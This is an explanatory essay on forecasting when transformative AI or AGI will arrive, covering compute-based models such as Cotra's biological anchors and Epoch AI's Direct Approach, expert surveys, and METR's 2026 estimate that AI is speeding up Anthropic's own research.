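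The weakest part of his forecast was his estimate of the computing power required, which rose 100-fold while he was forecasting. On his 1974 chart, the cost of transistors fell 100-fold every decade, so this revision alone would delay the predicted date by about ten years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, but it bought roughly 500 times less. He also made a well-known forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges that it is human, by 2029. That forecast looks more accurate so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on the forecast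 calls for two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

Moravec expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades after the $1,000 machine. An H100 chip already runs at ten times his figure for the brain, but it can't do anything intelligent until someone trains a model to run on it. The brain's speed is only a guess at how large a computer it takes to run a mind, and it leaves out the computation needed for learning.

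### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her draft report estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI published a summary of the report with these figures:

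| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
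| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The evolution anchor assumes about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which differ in effective horizon length. This is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. Learning to run a company could require months of events for each lesson, and therefore far more computing. Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds, each equal to the data a person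 takes in during one second (three or four words when reading), and let it range from one second to a billion. She called it her largest source of uncertainty.

On the supply side, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. All three trends eventually level off in her model. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

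Two years later, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave probabilities of 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected. She also now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to the rest, and that developers could train such an AI with short horizons.

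### The input that moved the date

Even the revised median now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress. It cites John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data, which found that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's model assumed about 3.6-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the gap between the two growth rates for effective compute compounds to a factor of about 700, or five extra years of growth at the rate she assumed.

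Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because AlexNet's task was narrow and easy to optimize for, while nobody could yet optimize directly for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she should have adjusted the rate in the other direction.

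With corrected inputs, the model gives a date of 2030, but this supports the method less than it seems to. Crox ran Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds AI's own contribution to research and had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Agreement between the 2030 date and what forecasters now believe also doesn't test whether either is right.

The threefold rate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues describe measuring it either by how much less compute a newer model needs to reach an old level of capability, or by how much more capable models become at a fixed amount of compute. Both methods give a single average, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues is misleading. It cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. For small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, it finds the gain could have been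 as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over a decade.

The paper attributes this gap to a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more data with the same compute.

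If that is right, extending threefold growth to 2050 assumes that researchers will find more changes as large as the transformer. Part of the measured gain in algorithms came from running them at larger scale, so a slowdown in training compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. A model that treats compute and algorithms as separate trends, as Cotra's did, will overestimate the pace of progress after spending reaches its ceiling.

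### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that replaced the biological anchors with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As L approaches E, a judge has to read more of the model's text to distinguish it confidently from a person's.

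Epoch AI asked how much compute would make a model's scientific writing indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a paper, about 5,600 tokens. It set an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for that length and assumed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell the two apart. Both figures came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI called the factor of 53 perhaps the most subjective figure in the model.

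It treated the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate science that take less computing power than imitating scientists' text. To allow for this, it moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied the gap, measured in powers of ten, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. It also adjusted for the fact that runs of 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

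The model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures as what the trends implied, not as its overall view. The model's 10th percentile, 2025, has passed without an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, but this is only mild evidence against the model. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as the 2023 runs, so repeating the last adjustment today would raise the requirement somewhat.

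A bigger problem is that the scaling law describes learning to predict text, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from rewarding models for solving problems. A model can get much better at solving problems without its text becoming any harder to tell from a person's. Epoch AI's warning that imitating human text might take more computing power than other ways of reaching the same capabilities now looks well founded, but nobody has an equally simple formula for training by reward.

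### An illustrative case in powers of ten

In a simplified version of these models, suppose the best guess for the compute a capability requires with today's algorithms is 10^34 FLOP, and the exponent is normally distributed around 34 with a standard deviation of 4. The anchors from a human lifetime to evolution all lie within two standard deviations of that guess.

Let the supply of effective compute be 27 now, 35 in 2034 and 41.4 in 2050, also in powers of ten. It grows tenfold a year until 2034, about when spending on one run might reach its ceiling, and then about 2.5-fold a year. The chance that supply meets the requirement by year t is

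P(t) = Φ((supply in year t − 34) / 4)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. For 2034 this is Φ(0.25), or 60 percent.

The formula also gives a 4 percent chance that today's compute is already enough. But the capability has not arrived, so the forecaster removes that 4 percent and rescales the rest:

P(t, given no arrival yet) = (P(t) − P(2026)) / (1 − P(2026))

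| Year | Supply (power of ten) | Chance that supply is enough | Chance given no arrival by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 | 4% | 0% |
| 2030 | 31 | 23% | 19% |
| 2034 | 35 | 60% | 58% |
| 2042 | 38.2 | 85% | 85% |
| 2050 | 41.4 | 97% | 97% |

The eight fast years before 2034 account for 58 percent of the probability, or about 7 points a year, and the next sixteen account for 38 percent, or 2.4 points a year. The yearly probability is higher before 2034 mainly because the supply of computing power grows tenfold in less time while spending is rising. Each tenfold increase adds a similar amount of probability in both periods, about 7 points before 2034 and 6 points after. The faster growth in supply is why many forecasts based on compute give a high chance to the next decade and a falling chance per year after that, even though nothing about the capability itself makes the 2030s more likely.

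Removing the whole 4 percent assumes that developers would have found the capability as soon as they had enough compute. Epoch AI's adjustment is smaller because it assumes that the capability arrives at random and takes time even with enough compute. The choice of adjustment hardly matters when the chance for today is 4 percent, but it would matter a great deal if that chance were 40 percent.

Other inputs change the result more. If supply grew 3.6-fold a year, as in Cotra's model, the chance by 2034 would drop from 58 to 23 percent. If the requirement instead had a mean of 37, the median of her long-horizon anchor, the chance would drop to 30 percent.

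The supply assumed for 2050 is also generous. If the largest run then uses between 10^32 and 10^34 FLOP, better algorithms have to add seven to nine powers of ten to reach it. Cotra capped their contribution at between one and five powers of ten, depending on the anchor, and the median cap in the Direct Approach was about five. A run of 10^33 FLOP with five powers of ten from algorithms gives a supply of 38 powers of ten, which lowers the chance by 2050 from 97 to 83 percent.

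### Is the brain an arbitrary yardstick?

A common objection is that nothing connects the computing done by ancient worms to the computing needed to train a language model. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors for similar reasons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Others pointed out that the anchors are spread over 13 powers of ten, so a forecaster can get nearly any date by changing how much weight each one gets.

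The anchors are arbitrary, but the date depends on them less than one might expect. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the date by three years. After growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the same error moves it by seven and a half years. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard and still finds the anchors useful for setting limits on the date, which requires only that the lowest and highest anchors be roughly right.

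Astral Codex Ten also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and transformative AI has not arrived. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of data a model must process to get each piece of feedback in training. A model trained mostly on quick feedback may still complete long tasks, and current models' success at day-long software work is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra first assumed.

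A better criticism is that Cotra's error range was too narrow. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that her elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and that some of these were rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, added that she should have used distributions instead of single values for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. With a distribution for that rate, she would have given the years before 2030 more than 8 percent probability.

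### Does compute alone produce ability?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it was short two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, we can't predict when AI will gain a capability by projecting computing power.

The evidence since then mostly supports Moravec. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and worked well only once researchers had enough compute. The latest example is the sudden improvement in AI agents at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that critics had said AI was missing several ingredients, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job). He saw no progress on any of them, yet agents became good enough for programmers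 to delegate whole projects to them. The best explanation he found was more compute and data, combined with reinforcement learning.

But he finds that this recipe falls short on work that no program can check. AI systems did much worse when researchers had them run a real shop and café. Wiblin thinks AI progress on long, messy tasks could lag behind progress on software by many years, and he counts the nature of this gap among the four biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive. If the problem is a lack of feedback, more compute will help only as far as developers can find ways to score such work.

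A forecaster can include this doubt as a separate probability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the capability needs something that compute cannot provide before 2050. In the illustrative case, the chance of reaching the capability by 2034 falls from 58 to 47 percent, and the chance by 2050 falls from 97 to 77 percent. The change to the 2050 figure is larger than almost any that would come from a better estimate of the 2050 compute supply. Cotra similarly thought her own model overstated the chance of early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

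### Why one survey gave 2047 and 2116

Forecasters can also ask experts for a date directly. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. It gave the same chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

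Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded jobs for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

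Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about surgeons may bring to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" does not.

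The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the participants gave the year by which they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and their 50 percent date for all tasks was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50 percent date 34 years away. The 17-year gap between the two groups is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date since the 2022 survey, which predated ChatGPT's release.

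The researchers surveyed in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) estimated that halving the fall in computing costs over the previous decade would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The differences were small, though, and opinions varied widely. The researchers also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, as Wiblin reports, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

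### Forecasts from 2026

A newer panel's date is slightly later than the first date from the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

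These medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median is later. They put 75 percent of the conditional probability before 2065, which suggests an overall median in the late 2050s. The target is also easier than "every task" in the 2023 survey, since it excludes physical work and a tenth of non-physical work. Yet the panel, asked two and a half years after that survey, gave a later date. Differences in who answers and how the question is asked can evidently outweigh differences in how hard the target is.

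Laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, with no condition on cost or on particular occupations. The AI Futures Project has a narrower target, an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and expects it probably in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

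| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A commercial system beats strong professionals at most non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
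| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 to 2029 |

Some forecasts give a date for a capability without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Scored?"), points out that the report scores its predictions each year but gives no definition of AGI for scoring this one. The report counted two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

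Short-term forecasts are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If that ratio also held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035.

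The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same tendency. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

These errors are a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, though not by any definite amount. They concern measures such as software benchmarks, where progress has been fastest, while the panel's AGI has to cover every office job. Epoch AI examined a group at the other extreme, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. The group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, but its date for human-level AI also depends on how much of people's work the benchmarks represent, which a year of scores could not test.

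## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

A trend fitted to past AI progress reflects the work of a growing number of human researchers using a growing number of chips. If AI systems now do part of the research, progress depends partly on how good AI already is, and the past rate may not hold. Each improvement could come sooner than the last as better AI does more of the work, or the effect could fade as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

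### The loop in three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this feedback as a loop with three stages:

1. Capability to labor. A more capable AI does more research work. Better algorithms let the same chips do more of it, and the AI also takes over tasks that only people could do before.
2. Labor to total effort. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so ten times the labor may produce much less than ten times the effort.
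3. Effort to capability. More effort produces better AI, but the easiest improvements go first.

The loop then starts again from a higher level of capability. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to speed up even if computing power stays fixed.

### A simple growth equation

Let A be the gain from better algorithms since some reference year, L the amount of research labor, and C the computing power available for experiments. A simple model of research is

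growth rate of A = k × L^a × C^(1−a) / A^b

Here k sets the overall pace, a is the weight of labor in total research effort, and b sets how much harder progress becomes as A rises. Economists call this way of combining two inputs a Cobb-Douglas function.

In this model, algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing. If a and b are both 0.5 and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, effort has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

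Now suppose that AI does all the research, that its labor is proportional to A^m, and that C is fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(am − b). That rate rises over time if am is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if am is smaller. The table keeps a and b at 0.5 and starts with a doubling that takes eight months.

| m | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the next doubling | Gain after 24 years |
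|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 years | 4 months | Infinite after 10 years |
| 1.0 | 6.7 years | 8 months | 36 doublings, or about 70 billion-fold |
| 0.8 | 9.3 years | 16 months | 18 doublings, or about 350,000-fold |

In the top row, some limit outside the equation would constrain progress within ten years, because no real quantity can become infinite. When algorithms become ten times as good, research labor rises 16-fold if m is 1.2 and sixfold if m is 0.8. Nobody can measure m precisely enough to tell which row applies.

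*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes another parameter that matters just as much, λ, which accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. In the example, a λ of 0.8 would make progress fade in all three rows.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, looking for signs of this loop. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On November 5, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3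 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

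METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

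Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

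The benchmark estimate is therefore better supported than the 80 percent figure, but it covers one company over one year, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of the benchmarks it uses.

### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A steeper slope would change the forecast for 2050 much more than a one-time jump. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. At the earlier pace, a single jump of ten points would make AECI reach every later level about eight months sooner. Doubling the slope would fit 24 years of progress into 12.

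Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models in METR's chart keep improving faster than the old trend, which rules out a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger line of models, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's public models alone could fit that pattern.

A jump combined with a steeper slope fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. But the error bars are large enough that the apparent changes in slope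 could be noise.

The delay limits which models could have caused the acceleration. Mythos could not have sped up the research that produced it, so if AI help explains the faster progress from Mythos onwards, that help must have come from earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation for the break. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's scores made a similar break in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This would fit Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and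 a trend two to three times as steep.

If that is what happened, Anthropic's slope should now stay roughly constant. If AI's help with research caused the break and keeps growing, the slope should steepen again. The newest score does not show which explanation is right. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed to an unreleased Anthropic model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. A commenter calculated that this was in line with the recent trend.

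A measure that leaves out reinforcement learning could help separate the explanations. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure does not depend on later training. If AECI had sped up while the loss kept falling at its old rate, later training would be the likelier source of the gains. That alone would not show whether people or AI had improved the training.

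### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used three steps to estimate how much more. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

First, Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If training compute and algorithms had contributed equally to past growth on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as training compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She widened the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

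Next, she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, setting a to 0.5 in the equation above. If experiment compute grows as before, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI then has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the labor increase would be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

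Cotra compares a tenfold increase here to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would duplicate work and need meetings.

The result is sensitive to each assumption:

- With Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold growth from algorithms, the algorithms would have to speed up about 3.5-fold, above the range that Cotra used.
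- If labor had a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the second step would give 3.5-fold to 7.4-fold. With a weight of 0.3, it would give 10-fold to 39-fold.
- For the last step, suppose algorithms used to improve 2.8-fold a year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. They are now 2.2 times better than the old trend would have made them. With a and b equal, labor has to rise by another factor of 2.2, to between 9 and 20 times its old level.

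Anthropic staff informally report that using the company's internal models has raised their own output roughly 12-fold. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

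Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller increase. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than this calculation assumes. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI tends to write longer code and researchers now write some code that is barely useful.

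By the same formula, a tenfold increase would require a 12.5-fold rise in researchers' output on everything except coding. Code output has probably grown since the spring. If it has reached 20 times the old level, output on the other work would still have to rise fivefold. So Cotra's figure is plausible only if AI already helps a great deal with choosing experiments and interpreting results. Otherwise, AI probably accounts for less of the doubling than METR guessed.

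### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

The AI Futures Project has a detailed model of this loop, and METR's result surprised the group. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. Progress then seemed to fall behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

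In August 2026 the group changed how it forecasts when coding will be automated, though its dates moved only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers to the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human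 researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 percent.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
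| Extend the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most depend on METR's report or on other data from Anthropic. The earliest date comes from keeping only the small fraction of the model's runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats an uncertain estimate as an observation.

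A forecaster who trusted the August model would have changed the forecast less. Suppose a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold made METR five times as likely to report its result as a smaller speed-up would. A 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large would then rise to 17 percent. The forecaster would need much stronger evidence, or would have to lose confidence in the model, to consider it the most likely case.

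There were good reasons to lose some confidence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more six weeks before METR's report. Kwa had guessed in July that it could reach 2-fold within a year or so. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. Until someone finds the fault, the model's new dates should have a wider error range than its old ones.

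### Where the loop could stall

Compute for experiments is the most discussed bottleneck. In a Cobb-Douglas function, more labor can always make up for scarce compute to some extent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and it equals 1 in that function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies. In the basic version, labor could easily replace compute. When the estimate allowed for experiments that have to grow with the largest models, σ fell to about zero, which means that extra labor without extra compute adds nothing.

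If labor and compute have equal weight, a tenfold rise in labor raises total effort 3.2-fold when σ is 1, 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is 0. When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double total effort.

Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strictest version of this view, since labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible. The figures above support his caution, because the low end of Cotra's range is a twofold speed-up in algorithms, which is also the maximum possible if σ is 0.5. Anthropic could therefore be close to such a ceiling even though the data so far show no sign of it.

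Compute may have caused some of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause. If so, researchers needed less help from AI than Cotra calculated. More chips could keep such a speed-up going for a while. Kwa estimates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, but this source of growth will weaken once spending reaches its ceiling.

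The second obstacle is that ideas get harder to find, which b represents in the equation. Davidson sees some recent evidence against a high b, because reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a time. This is a problem for skeptics, because if AI labor did not cause the faster progress and inputs did not grow faster, each unit of effort must have produced more than before. The last stage of the loop would then be stronger than expected. But a new training method may be a one-time gain, and a forecaster should not assume that another will arrive on schedule.

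AI's limited judgment on open-ended work may also slow the feedback loop. Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. OpenAI's agents also still fail at many of the longer tasks its researchers give them.

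Such gaps limit the overall speedup because research tasks depend on one another. If people still have to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research labor can speed up at most tenfold, however fast AI does the rest. Raising the limit to a hundredfold requires cutting the human share to one percent. The usual reply is that AI needs good judgment only about AI research, where experiments give clear feedback, and that a system good enough at this could help fix its own weaknesses elsewhere.

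Tadepalli doubts that last step. An AI that automates AI research may still need real-world data from medicine, business or law before it can outperform experts in those fields, and collecting that data takes time. METR's assessment concerns only AI research, so it provides no evidence about how long this would take. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but someone who accepts all of METR's findings could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

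### The range for 2050

The loop widens a 2050 forecast because it can push progress above the old trend, while a slowdown in its inputs can push progress below it. In the earlier illustrative case, effective compute grew tenfold a year until 2034, which matches 3.5-fold growth in training compute combined with 2.8-fold growth from algorithms. The chance of reaching the capability by 2034 was 58 percent. It would rise to 86 percent if algorithms instead followed the accelerating row of the growth table, and fall to 48 percent if they followed the fading row.

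The dates spread further apart for larger gains. Suppose algorithms can improve by at most five powers of ten, as some of the compute-based forecasts assume. They would reach that limit around 2033 if progress accelerated, 2037 if it held steady and 2046 if it faded. Changing m by only 0.2 in either direction produces this 13-year range.

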